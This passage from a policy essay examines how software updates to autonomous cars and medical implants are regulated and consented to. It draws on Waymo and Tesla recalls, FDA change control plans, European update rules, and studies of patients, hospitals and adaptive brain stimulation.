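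The restriction on freeway driving protected people during those weeks. Waymo's own committee imposed it without an outside order, and the company also decided when to lift it. The version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June, a day after the updates began, described the remedy in two general sentences, with more detail to follow. NHTSA received the fuller description on 2 July, a week after Waymo had begun returning cars to the freeway. It listed better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them, lower speed when the car detects that it may be in one, and more help from remote staff. NHTSA may have learned more informally, but the filings don't show that it checked the remedy before the cars went back.

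### Restricting the cars before repairing them

Waymo used the same approach, more quickly, for flooded roads. On 20 April 2026 one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. The limits applied to all 3,791 vehicles at once. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, while the final remedy was still in development.

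Limiting where a fleet may drive is useful because it requires no new driving software. This avoids the risk that a hurried update breaks something else, and the company can easily undo it. An operator can impose such limits because it chooses the routes, but a company that has sold its cars would have to stop customers from using roads they had paid to drive on.

Such limits depend on an accurate forecast, because a car that meets unexpected water outside the restricted area still has the original fault. They also reduce the pressure to finish the repair. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), requires Waymo to amend its report with a description of the remedy, which at least keeps the question of a repair open.

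### Cars that belong to their drivers

Tesla's recall of 12 December 2023 covered about two million cars, including every model it had produced with any version of Autopilot. Autopilot manages the car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In its filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse."

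The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever;
- stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers whom the system has forced off it three or five times, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera;
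- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

Owners could refuse the first of these, the single-pull option, and could turn it off at any time. It was meant to help when a driver nudges the wheel by accident, which can cancel the steering but leave the cruise control on. The driver may not realise that the car has stopped steering itself. With the option on, the same nudge cancels both, and the car slows noticeably. But Tesla left the option off in cars that were already on the road, so owners had to find it in a menu and turn it on. NHTSA's testers confirmed that a driver could change the setting while the car was moving.

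The suspension, by contrast, lets the maker's software overrule the owner. It withdraws a function of the car for a week, and Tesla described no menu setting to prevent it. So a single recall left one safety measure up to owners but not another. The more defensible rule would depend on who bears the risk. A driver who thinks the car is steering when it isn't also endangers people in other cars, which is a good reason to have the safer setting on by default and to block changes to it while driving.

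Owners could also delay the whole package by not installing it. NHTSA asked Tesla for the dates when it sent the recall software to each car and when the car installed it, and the gap between them shows how long the fix went uninstalled. The agency has published no breakdown of the reasons for delays, which could include an owner objecting, an owner not noticing the update, or a car having no internet connection.

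### Did the Autopilot remedy work?

NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024, announced in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after counting 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. In nine the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip on a slippery road, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the steering while the cruise control stayed on. The optional setting was meant to prevent this last kind of crash, but it is not public whether those five drivers had switched it on.

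Twenty crashes among some 1.8 million updated cars do not show that the remedy failed. Judging that requires crash rates per mile with and without the remedy, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileages needed to calculate them. Tests at NHTSA's vehicle research centre are more informative: with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began.

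Two of NHTSA's other concerns are about who controls the fix once it is released. After deploying the remedy, Tesla changed the sensitivity of one of its five parts, the monitoring that follows switching Autopilot on. It also released updates aimed at skids on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes without including them in the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

One company holds the only key that can change every car. When a workshop replaces a brake hose, the new hose stays in the car, but a software remedy lasts only until the next release. The maker can then weaken or improve it, and the owner may not notice. Updates outside a recall also come without a recall's letters to owners and quarterly reports, so if one repairs a safety defect, the public record understates how many defects the cars had.

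This is a serious gap for an AI driving system that gets new software every few weeks. Waymo's school-bus fault was a side effect of a release with another purpose, and a future release could accidentally undo a recall remedy. A rule could require makers to list the remedies still in force, test each new release against them, and tell the regulator before deliberately altering one. This would slow releases, including safety fixes, so the rule should probably cover only recall remedies.

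NHTSA does not appear to have announced any outcome of the Autopilot query. In July 2026 it closed a separate Tesla inquiry, opened in 2022, into sudden braking in 695,000 cars, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That decision is unrelated to whether Autopilot's warnings keep drivers attentive.

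### Why thirteen days

Tesla's wireless link is as capable as Waymo's, yet Tesla took far longer to reach its last cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 of the 2,031,220 Autopilot cars as remedied for the first quarter of 2024, about three and a half months after the filing. That left 209,254 without the fix, or 54 times the number of cars in Waymo's recall. The share of cars fixed rose to 97.6% by the third quarter of 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025.

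| Correction | Who owns the cars | Cars | Share corrected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads (limits on driving only) | Waymo | 3,791 | 100% | same day |
| Waymo, construction zones | Waymo | 3,871 | 100% | 13 days |
| Tesla, camera delay | customers | 218,868 | over 99.92% | 40 days at most |
| Tesla, Autopilot | customers | 2,031,220 | 89.7% | about 3.5 months |
| Tesla, Autopilot | customers | 2,031,220 | 98.8% | about two years |

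The camera recall's update reached 99.92% of the recalled cars owned by customers in less than six weeks, but the recall included only cars that had recently run version 2026.8.6. Nearly all of these cars were therefore online and belonged to people who install updates, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that ownership matters. The Autopilot recall is a better guide to how a safety update spreads through all privately owned cars, because it included cars back to the 2012 model year, whether or not anyone still kept them connected.

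Its final figure is probably a little too low, though. Of the 23,728 cars still without the remedy at the end of 2025, Tesla listed none as scrapped, stolen or exported, although some almost certainly were, given the fleet's size and age.

The wireless link accounts for the first nine-tenths of installations, and ownership for much of the difference after that. Waymo knew which software each car was running because it owned them all. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* pointed out that no owner could leave the update uninstalled. Waymo could also hold any car back from service until it had the update, and it had a commercial reason to hurry because it was keeping its cars off the freeways in the meantime. Tesla's customers could keep using Autopilot on the old software.

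Fleet size also played some part, since a few thousand cars of one generation are easier to update than two million cars of many ages. But a maker of privately owned cars cannot reach a 13-day target by improving its servers alone. It would have to install updates without asking, or disable functions until the owner agrees, and either would weaken the right to consent that private ownership protects. Disabling only the faulty function looks like the better compromise for driver assistance, because the owner keeps a working car and can still refuse the update, while other road users are no longer exposed to the fault.

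Other makers now send recall fixes wirelessly to customers' cars too. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, recalled 848,511 vehicles in August 2026 because radio software could hide the rear camera image, and most owners were to get the fix over the air, according to CBT News' *Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after vehicles entered active construction zones*. The Autopilot figures alone cannot show how much wireless fixes improve on workshop repairs. But NHTSA could compare the two methods on cars of the same make and age, because makers also send it quarterly counts for recalls that need a workshop visit.

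### Every car updated, and the fault back

Waymo's June update reached every car in the recall, but its cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November the company sent another update to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

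This time California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar it from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited the three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, including those outside the DMV's jurisdiction, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

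On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the remedy was still in development and that the cars are staying off the freeway for the time being. The second concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished that update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

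The June remedy may have worked, and the autumn incidents may have had a different cause. The November recall includes sixth-generation vehicles that the June one left out, and Waymo spoke of unusual circumstances. The company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and it says its cars are in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A road crew in one of those lanes would still have been at risk. The regulator could tell from the 100% completion rate that every car had the new software, but not whether the cars would now keep out of roadworks.

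The school-bus recall raises the same problem over a longer period. About a year after the company finished that update, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents behind the query happened after Waymo had reported the remedy complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and it had asked the company to stop driving at the hours when children are picked up and dropped off. In an email dated 24 November 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop driving at those hours, according to the district's account in CBT News.

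Waymo plainly had the means to limit its fleet. Five months later, it kept all its cars away from roads at risk of flooding within a day of a single event involving an empty car. But the district had no authority over the company's permit, and the federal agency had asked a question without giving an order. Only Waymo had the power to limit the fleet, so the outcome of the request depended on its own view of the risk. There are reasons not to let every school district stop a fleet remotely, but there is much less reason to let a company refuse such a request without publishing its evidence that the cars are safe at those hours.

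NHTSA could also learn of a failed fix sooner than it did here. The quarterly recall reports count the vehicles that have received a remedy. Driverless cars record what happens around them, so the agency could also ask how many times the fault has recurred since the fix.

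## Approving a change: regulators beforehand, users at installation

No outside body approved Waymo's June 2026 software before the cars ran it, and passengers had no say. With implants, the FDA reviews many changes before release, and patients can refuse an update by not going to the clinic to have it installed. Regulators and patients are good at judging different things, so whose approval matters depends on what the new software does.

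### Patches, fixes and changes in behaviour

A security patch closes a route through which an outsider could access or control the device. Abbott intended its 2017 pacemaker firmware as such a patch, and patients should have noticed no difference. A defect fix makes the device work as its maker meant it to, as when Tesla corrected a delay in its cars' rear camera image. A behaviour change makes the device act differently where nothing was wrong, as when Waymo altered how its cars predict other road users' intentions.

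Someone competent has to check that a security patch fixes the vulnerability and changes nothing else, which few users can do. Users mostly have a stake in when and where the patch is installed, because installation can go wrong. If the update fixes a defect, the regulator also needs to know that the defect existed, or the company could correct it quietly. If the update changes the device's behaviour, a regulator can judge whether the new behaviour is safe for most people, but only the patient, with a doctor's help, can decide whether to have it in their own body.

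Releases often combine fixes with changes in behaviour. Abbott's 2018 defibrillator firmware, for example, contained both security protections and a battery alarm. AI makes the two harder to separate. A programmer can often correct a conventional fault by rewriting a few lines and testing the parts of the program that depend on them. Correcting an AI model often means retraining it, which adjusts numbers throughout the model and can change how it responds to cases unrelated to the fault. A company that retrains a model to fix a defect should therefore test the update as a change in behaviour.

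Under US medical device law, the review a change needs depends on its effect. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, which shows that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. According to the FDA, such a device needs a new submission if a change could "significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness, or if there is a major change to its intended use. The highest-risk devices, including pacemakers, go through premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs the agency's agreement. A patch that a company could simply document in its own records for a thermometer might therefore need FDA approval for an implant.

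### How the FDA approves changes in advance

If every retrained model needed a new submission, a manufacturer might leave an outdated model running to avoid the paperwork. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes to a device that the agency approves in advance. The FDA published guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers models that people retrain by hand and models that go on learning automatically. Unlike the statute, the guidance does not bind manufacturers.

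To see how a plan works, imagine an insulin pump whose AI predicts blood sugar an hour ahead and sets the dose.

1. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, why, and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the company can test. "Retrain the prediction model on data from more users, with the same inputs" is specific in this sense, while "improve the algorithm" is not.
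2. It writes a protocol for making and testing the changes. This covers how it will manage data, retrain the model, measure performance and release the update, and it fixes the pass mark in advance. The test data should be data that the model has never seen, generally from several sites that did not supply the training data, and should represent the people who will use the pump.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will control the risks.
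4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and has to be satisfied with every change on the list. If the two sides cannot agree on the plan, the agency may authorise the device without it.
5. Later, the company makes a listed change and runs the tests. If the new model passes, the company records the result and releases the update without a new submission. If the change is not on the list, or the company departs from the protocol, it probably needs a new submission first.

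Releasing a significant change that breaks the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded," and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction. A company can skip a listed change without breaking the plan, so patients cannot count on receiving the improvements in it.

Changes must also stay within the device's intended use, as Healthcare Dive reports, so the imaginary pump's plan could not allow it to start treating a different disease. When a company seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing a new device with an older one that has a plan, it must use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, each version could be slightly worse than the last and still pass as equivalent. However, the FDA does not intend to re-examine changes that a company has already made in line with its plan.

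An early example is Caption Guidance, software that coaches a health worker through taking ultrasound pictures of the heart, which the FDA authorised with a change plan in February 2020, before Congress had written such plans into law. Updating it is less risky than updating an implant or an insulin pump, because a cardiologist could reject poor pictures, whereas a worse pump would deliver the wrong dose before anyone looked. The FDA has since authorised plans through all its main review routes, including premarket approval, according to Healthcare Dive. The agency particularly encourages makers of implants and life-sustaining devices to discuss a plan with its reviewers before applying.

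The plan protects patients as a group better than it protects any one of them. Suppose the retrained pump keeps 93% of test patients within their target range, up from 90%. The update would probably pass, but the gain could come from 5% of patients moving into the range and 2% dropping out of it. Among 100,000 users, the update would then make 2,000 people worse off. The FDA wants performance to hold up across groups defined by age, sex, race and severity of disease, which would catch some of these cases. But a patient who does badly on the new model may not belong to any group that the company measured.

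### What users learn about a planned change

The FDA can require labelling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, and can require the company to give notice if the device stops working as the plan intended. Other disclosures to users are only recommended. The label should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, that users may have to install updates, and that updates may alter how the device performs, what data it takes in or how to use it. After a change, the company should add a description of what it changed, the data behind the change, the device's current performance and how the company informs users, for example through updated instructions or a version history. A public summary should cover the planned changes and the tests, without trade secrets.

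None of this involves asking the patient for permission. A version history informs only people who look it up, and someone whose pump has begun to dose differently may first notice through unexplained readings. It would be safer to notify the patient and the prescribing doctor of a change in treatment before installation, and to say whether the old model remains available.

### European rules for vehicles and connected products

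Vehicle makers in Europe work under UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It covers cars, vans, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles whose software the maker can update. The United States does not apply it.

The FDA approves particular future changes, whereas authorities under Regulation 156 mainly approve the company's way of handling changes. The manufacturer must run a software update management system, which an authority assesses and certifies for up to three years. For each update, the company must work out whether it affects anything the authority approved when it cleared the vehicle type for sale, such as braking or steering. If it does, the company must return to the authority, which may accept the change or ask for more tests. Otherwise, the company documents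 its reasoning and releases the update.

That gives an outsider a chance, which NHTSA does not have, to stop some faulty updates before they reach the road. But the company is the first to judge whether an update touches an approved system, and it can miss a side effect, as Waymo did with school buses in August 2025.

Before an update is installed, Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to be able to tell the user its purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long installation will take, what will not work in the meantime and how to install the update safely. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded. If installing it while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during the update. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or be left in a safe state. But the regulation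 does not require consent, so a manufacturer could comply without giving the user any way to decline.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU, does give users a way to decline updates. Where automatic security updates are suitable, products must install them by default, but must also give users a clear and easy way to opt out and let them postpone an update temporarily. Makers must also supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. This separation matters as much as the opt-out, because people should not have to give up a security patch to avoid a new function they dislike.

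But the Act excludes medical devices and motor vehicles covered by their own EU laws, so its opt-out doesn't apply to pacemakers or cars. It also excludes certified aviation products and marine equipment. Automatic updates aren't the default for products whose users would not expect them, especially in critical or industrial settings, where an unplanned update could interrupt operations. A power plant's control equipment could easily be such a product, whereas a home router or a rooftop solar inverter would usually get the automatic updates and the opt-out.

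| | Predetermined change control plan | UN Regulation 156 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | medical devices in the US, with FDA guidance for those using AI | road and farm vehicles with updatable software, in countries that apply it | most connected products sold in the EU |
| Main exclusions | changes outside the authorised plan or the intended use | vehicles in the US | medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products, marine equipment |
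| In force | law since December 2022 | all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 | reporting duties since September 2026, the update rule from December 2027 |
| What the user gets | information about changes | information before and after installation | automatic security updates with an opt-out |

The owner of a router will therefore have the clearest legal route to refuse an update. A patient has to rely on the general law of consent to medical treatment, which developed around procedures that a doctor performs. That law fits a pacemaker update at a clinic well enough, but it fits less well when a company changes a dosing model overnight.

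### How people choose when a device might be insecure

The value of consent also depends on how people use it. The best experimental evidence comes from Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Clinical Risk*, the study cited earlier on trust in physicians. They recruited 3,254 Americans online, balanced by age, sex and race to match the census, and excluded 588 for unfinished, inattentive or rushed answers. Only 6% of the remaining 2,666 had a medical device of their own.

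The researchers asked participants to imagine that they needed a pacemaker. One model connected to the internet, which allowed remote monitoring but brought some risk of hacking. The other was safer from hackers but more likely to miss a medical emergency. The story varied between participants. The information came from the patient's own healthcare provider, the FDA or the manufacturer, and this source either called the likelihood of a hack "low" or was "unsure" of it. A hack could expose private data or cause physical injury, and the health benefit was modest or large.

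About two-thirds chose the connected model. The differences between groups were large for some factors and negligible for others:

| Comparison | Chose the connected pacemaker |
|---|---|
| Highest quarter for trust in physicians / lowest quarter | 76.7% / 52.0% |
| Hack could expose data / cause injury | 74.5% / 59.9% |
| Likelihood of hacking "low" / "unsure" | 69.3% / 59.8% |
| Information from provider / FDA / manufacturer | 67.1% / 65.3% / 64.6% |

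In every version of this first choice, the patient's own provider delivered the information, and only the provider's source for it varied. The experiment therefore suggests that a doctor gains little by mentioning the FDA, but it does not show that a letter straight from a manufacturer would work as well as a conversation with a doctor.

The accurate answer for regulators to give about Abbott's pacemakers in 2017 was "we don't know." But people in the experiment who were told "unsure" behaved as if the risk were higher than low. A notice that admits uncertainty may therefore scare some patients away from a useful device, while one that calls an unknown risk low may persuade them without justification. Whoever writes the notice has considerable influence over a choice that formally belongs to the patient.

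In the second half, the researchers asked everyone to assume they had the connected pacemaker, then told them it had a security vulnerability. Patients could switch off its internet connection at a short appointment, without surgery or cost, but would lose remote monitoring. In response, 44.9% said they were likely to disconnect and 44.5% said they were unlikely to. Their original choice of pacemaker best predicted their answer. Of those who had preferred the unconnected model, 82.1% were likely to disconnect, while 61.4% of those who had preferred the connected one were unlikely to. The type of harm mattered again, with 52.7% likely to disconnect when a hack could injure them and 31.2% when it could only expose their data.

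Longer warnings did not frighten people into disconnecting. A detailed FDA letter advising patients on what they could do slightly raised the share with at least moderate confidence in the security information, from 83.6% to 84.9%. Among people who got a short notice from their provider about a possible injury, that share fell from 87.5% to 84.2%. The differences are small, and the detailed letters went only to people facing a risk of injury, but the results weaken the common excuse that explaining a vulnerability will cause panic. At the start, only 7.4% of participants said they needed no further information, and 77.6% wanted to know how to reduce the chance of an attack.

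The experiment did not offer participants a patch, so its results cannot be used to predict how many people would refuse one. People imagining themselves as patients also have no symptoms and no doctor to question. But the experiment helps explain why asking for consent once, at implantation, is not enough. If the first decision largely settles the later ones, a patient who agreed to a connected device may keep agreeing out of habit after the facts have changed.

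### Who decides in a hospital

Patients usually take no part in deciding whether to install a change to equipment that a hospital owns. Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025), in *Patching Up*, interviewed 20 people at nine hospitals or hospital groups in the Netherlands, Italy and the UK, and three at large device manufacturers. They also collected details of 25 updates to devices such as infusion pumps, patient monitors and scanners. The study did not cover implants or equipment that patients use at home.

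The manufacturer decides how serious a weakness is and issues the update, and the hospital decides whether and when to install it. Technicians often make that decision, though the clinical departments usually have the final say. In some hospitals, medical physicists also take part and check the release notes. No hospital tracked all the available updates and weaknesses for its devices. One had about 400 suppliers, many with their own websites for announcing updates, and technicians checked them when they had time.

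Remote updating was rare even where manufacturers offered it. Hospitals wanted to control when updates happened. At one, a laptop in a medical device began updating its operating system during operations. At another, a staff member accepted an update that took hours, and the hospital had to cancel half a day of appointments. One hospital had been trying to disable update prompts so that whoever started the machine could not accept them. All the installations in the study required someone to go to the device, often with a USB stick, and one organisation took six months to update 200 heart monitors.

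Cost and bundling also led hospitals to hold back on updates. Two participants put the price of one update to one device at about €10,000, although manufacturers supplied emergency patches for critical safety risks free. Companies commonly combined security patches with new functions, so hospitals that would have installed a patch alone with little debate also had to assess changes to screens and settings. One technician estimated that about 5% of updates caused a problem that required going back to the old version. Another participant said that several manufacturers refused to supply release notes.

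These accounts come from 23 people, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and hospitals with weaker security may have been less willing to talk. But the reasons given for refusing updates are specific and mostly sensible. A hospital that declines an update because it cannot find out what the update changes is making proper use of its power to refuse. Manufacturers could overcome much of this resistance by separating patches from new functions and publishing full release notes, while still letting hospitals decide when to install updates.

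### What clinicians expect to go wrong

Patients rely on their doctors, so clinicians' views of the danger matter. For *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick* (USENIX Security 2026), Thompson, Khalid and colleagues interviewed 12 US hospital clinicians (seven physicians, three nurses and two other practitioners who can prescribe). They then surveyed 303 clinical staff, 131 in the UK, 103 in the US and 69 in Canada, more than half of them nurses. Each survey participant considered up to two technologies they used daily and rated how likely and how harmful three failures would be: outsiders seeing the data, somebody altering the data or device, and the system becoming unavailable.

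Participants rated leaks the most likely, with 51.4% calling them somewhat or extremely likely. They rated tampering the least likely but by far the most harmful. Outages ranked between the two in both likelihood and harm. About 60% of the clinicians who answered about treatment equipment, such as infusion pumps and ventilators, had seen it go down within the past year, and 66.3% thought an outage could do critical or catastrophic harm.

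Nine of the 12 interviewees trusted themselves to spot an obviously false monitor reading or test result because it would not fit how the patient looked, and they would go by the patient's appearance. This is a safeguard on a ward, although in simulations by other researchers, clinicians who coped with a compromised device often failed to recognise the cause. It does little for a patient asleep at home whose implant has received a false command, because nobody is comparing the device with the patient.

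The study did not ask about approving updates, but its results fit the cardiologists' caution in 2017. An update that interrupts treatment for a few seconds resembles an outage, which most clinicians have experienced, while the attack it prevents resembles tampering, which they consider improbable. Since patients tend to follow their doctors, regulators who want patients to make an informed decision have to inform clinicians first.

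### A right to refuse

A right to refuse an update is easiest to justify for an implant. Medical ethics allows a competent adult to decline treatment, even unwisely, and an update can change the treatment an implant delivers. The patient also bears the risk of installation. The FDA may be correct that a new dosing model is better on average, but the 2,000 people in the pump example would be right to want the old one back.

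The right to refuse an update also protects people who never use it. A company that needs users' agreement has to explain what an update does, and it hears objections before every device has changed. Mistakes also reach fewer devices. Jeeps that had not installed the faulty update of October 2025, for example, did not have that fault. Car owners also have an argument from ownership, since a buyer who paid for certain functions has some claim to keep them.

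However, a refusal may reflect very little deliberation. In the pacemaker experiment, choices varied with trust and wording, and many of the Abbott patients without the firmware probably never received an offer. People who stay on old software also burden others, because the manufacturer has to test later patches against every version still in use. Their own risk can grow too, since attackers can learn from a published patch that the older version has a weakness.

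Neither users' poor judgment nor the cost of supporting old versions justifies changing someone's implant against their will. The argument from poor judgment would also take the choice of surgery away from patients, who choose it largely because they trust the surgeon. Medicine instead improves the explanation and leaves the choice with them. The cost of support is a reason to announce an end date, and perhaps to charge for longer support. Risk to other people is a much better reason to limit refusal.

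When a patient's AI implant needs a security patch, the clinic should recommend installing it, explain the odds as far as they are known, and accept a refusal. It should record refusals separately from cases where nobody raised the subject, which would make uptake figures much more informative. If the device allows it, a patient who worries more about the update than about losing remote monitoring could have the radio switched off, as Abbott offered for its older defibrillators. For a change in treatment, silence should not count as agreement. The patient could accept the FDA-authorised plan in general at implantation, but should still be asked before each significant change and be able to return to the previous model for a stated period.

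An unpatched implant can occasionally endanger others, for example if a defect might make the patient faint while driving. Doctors and licensing authorities can restrict driving until the patient has the fix, as they may for other conditions that cause blackouts. This removes the risk to other road users without intervening in the patient's body.

The same reasoning gives a stricter result for a car owner. Suppose the maker issues a correction for brakes that sometimes respond late. An owner who refuses it and keeps driving puts pedestrians at risk without their consent, so the right to refuse the update should not include the right to drive on the road. Refusing harms nobody if the car stays in a garage. Many countries already apply this rule to worn brake pads through compulsory inspections, though US federal law lets private owners decide whether to get recall repairs. If the fault is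 in driver assistance, the owner should be able to keep driving with that function switched off.

A security patch calls for something in between. One weakness could affect every car of a model, and an attacker could use it against people outside the cars as well as their owners. The maker could let the owner decline the patch but disconnect the car from the network until the patch is installed, provided that disconnecting it actually blocks the attack. The owner could still drive the car but would lose its remote services, which may include automatic emergency calls, so the maker should make that loss clear. The owner should be free to decline a change with no safety purpose, such as a new screen layout or a paid feature, and still receive every patch and fix.

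All of this depends on someone classifying each update honestly, and a manufacturer has reasons not to. It could make a commercial change compulsory by calling it a safety fix, or avoid a recall by calling a safety fix an improvement. Regulators would therefore need the power to check the classification. Authorities under Regulation 156 already see updates that affect approved systems, and the FDA sees the plans for AI devices. NHTSA learns an update's purpose mainly when the manufacturer files a recall or the agency starts asking about it.

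## Adjusting, overruling and switching off a device that treats the body

Consent to an update determines which software an implant runs, but a closed-loop device then changes the treatment many times a day without anyone's approval. The clinician sets the range it can work in, and the patient usually gets a few controls. How many controls the patient should have depends on the consequences of misusing them and on whether the device can affect the judgement needed to use them.

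### How a closed-loop device divides control

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. Standard continuous stimulation keeps the pulses at a constant strength, although symptoms vary with medication and sleep. In February 2025, Medtronic (2025) announced that the FDA had approved its adaptive version, which adjusts itself. Clinics can add it wirelessly to implants that patients already have, and the company said more than 40,000 people worldwide might be eligible, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic’s adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson’s disease*.

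The electrodes also record electrical activity around them. Activity in one frequency range, the beta band, tends to be stronger when the patient is slow and stiff. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* describes two modes, one that responds within milliseconds and one that takes minutes. The slower mode works like this:

1. The clinician chooses an upper and a lower threshold for the beta signal.
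2. The clinician also sets a minimum and a maximum strength for the pulses.
3. When the signal rises above the upper threshold, the implant increases the strength. When it falls below the lower threshold, the implant reduces it. In between, the strength stays where it is.

This algorithm applies fixed rules and does not learn, so it is closer to conventional software than to AI. An implant that ran a learned model could divide control in the same way, with the clinician setting limits on the model. But nobody can read and adjust the inside of a neural network the way a clinician can read and adjust a threshold.

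The limits on stimulation strength leave the algorithm little room to vary it. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) set up the slower mode in eight patients in Berlin. In those who kept it, the gap between minimum and maximum averaged 0.58 milliamps, compared with a usual constant strength of about 2 milliamps. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, a trial of stimulation timed to walking, the algorithm could vary the strength only between 50% and 100% of the value that clinicians had found best. The researchers set this minimum so that patients' other symptoms would still be treated.

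Narrow limits matter because the signal can be misleading. In the Berlin group, walking produced electrical interference that looked like beta activity, so the implant raised the stimulation when the patient moved. Too much stimulation can cause involuntary movements, which might produce the same interference and raise the stimulation further. The maximum stops that loop. The team lowered it for one patient, took the signal from the less affected side of the brain, and made the implant wait longer before reacting.

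Problems with the thresholds also left stimulation stuck at its minimum or maximum in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres at the first follow-up. Patients made an average of 7.8 visits before the settings were satisfactory or they gave up. One of the eight patients went back to continuous stimulation because the visits were more trouble than the expected benefit was worth.

### What the patient can change

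Patients with these implants carry a handset. Medtronic's *DBS therapy patient programmer Model TH91 for Percept™ neurostimulators* (2023) explains that they can use it to turn the therapy on and off, but warns them to talk to their clinician first because stopping can cause a medical emergency for some people. They can switch between preset programmes or adjust the strength only if the clinician has enabled those options. They can adjust the strength only within the clinician's limits, and a button restores the clinician's settings.

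That guide predates US approval of the adaptive mode, which can leave the patient with less control. Benjamin, a patient who had championed the technology, described this in Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026). When his implant did not detect a strong enough beta signal, it dropped to the lowest strength his clinic had allowed, a setting suited to sleep. Over several weeks he moved more slowly, slurred his speech and fell a few times. He could no longer make small adjustments himself and needed an appointment for each one. He switched back to continuous stimulation.

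This is one person's account, and Benjamin thinks his clinicians would agree with the choice. Overruling an algorithm can mean correcting it slightly or abandoning it, and he could only abandon it. He proposes letting patients adjust the range themselves. Raising the maximum could cause involuntary movements, so it would be safer to let patients raise the minimum during the day, up to a level the clinic has already tested.

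Automated insulin delivery gives patients more to do. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. Too much from a pump can cause unconsciousness, and too little damages the body over time. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the pump. In most systems the user still has to tell the pump about meals, can change the settings that determine doses, and can return to manual control. Products differ in how much users can choose. Omnipod 5 users select a glucose target between 110 and 150 milligrams per decilitre. The iLet starts from the patient's body weight alone, and users describe a meal only as usual, more than usual or less than usual.

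| | Adaptive brain stimulation | Automated insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm sets | strength of the pulses | background insulin and, in some systems, correction doses |
| The clinician sets | minimum, maximum, thresholds and electrode contacts | the prescription and, with the patient, the starting settings |
| The patient can change | on or off, and other settings if the clinician allows | meal doses or announcements and, in many systems, the target |
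| If the automation stops | constant stimulation | preset pump rates or injections |

It is reasonable that people with diabetes have more control over their devices than people with Parkinson's. A person with diabetes can see a glucose reading soon after a change and has usually spent years choosing doses. A person with Parkinson's feels stiffness or a tremor but cannot see the beta signal, and cannot easily tell whether the stimulation, the last pill or a bad night caused the symptoms.

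### What patients want

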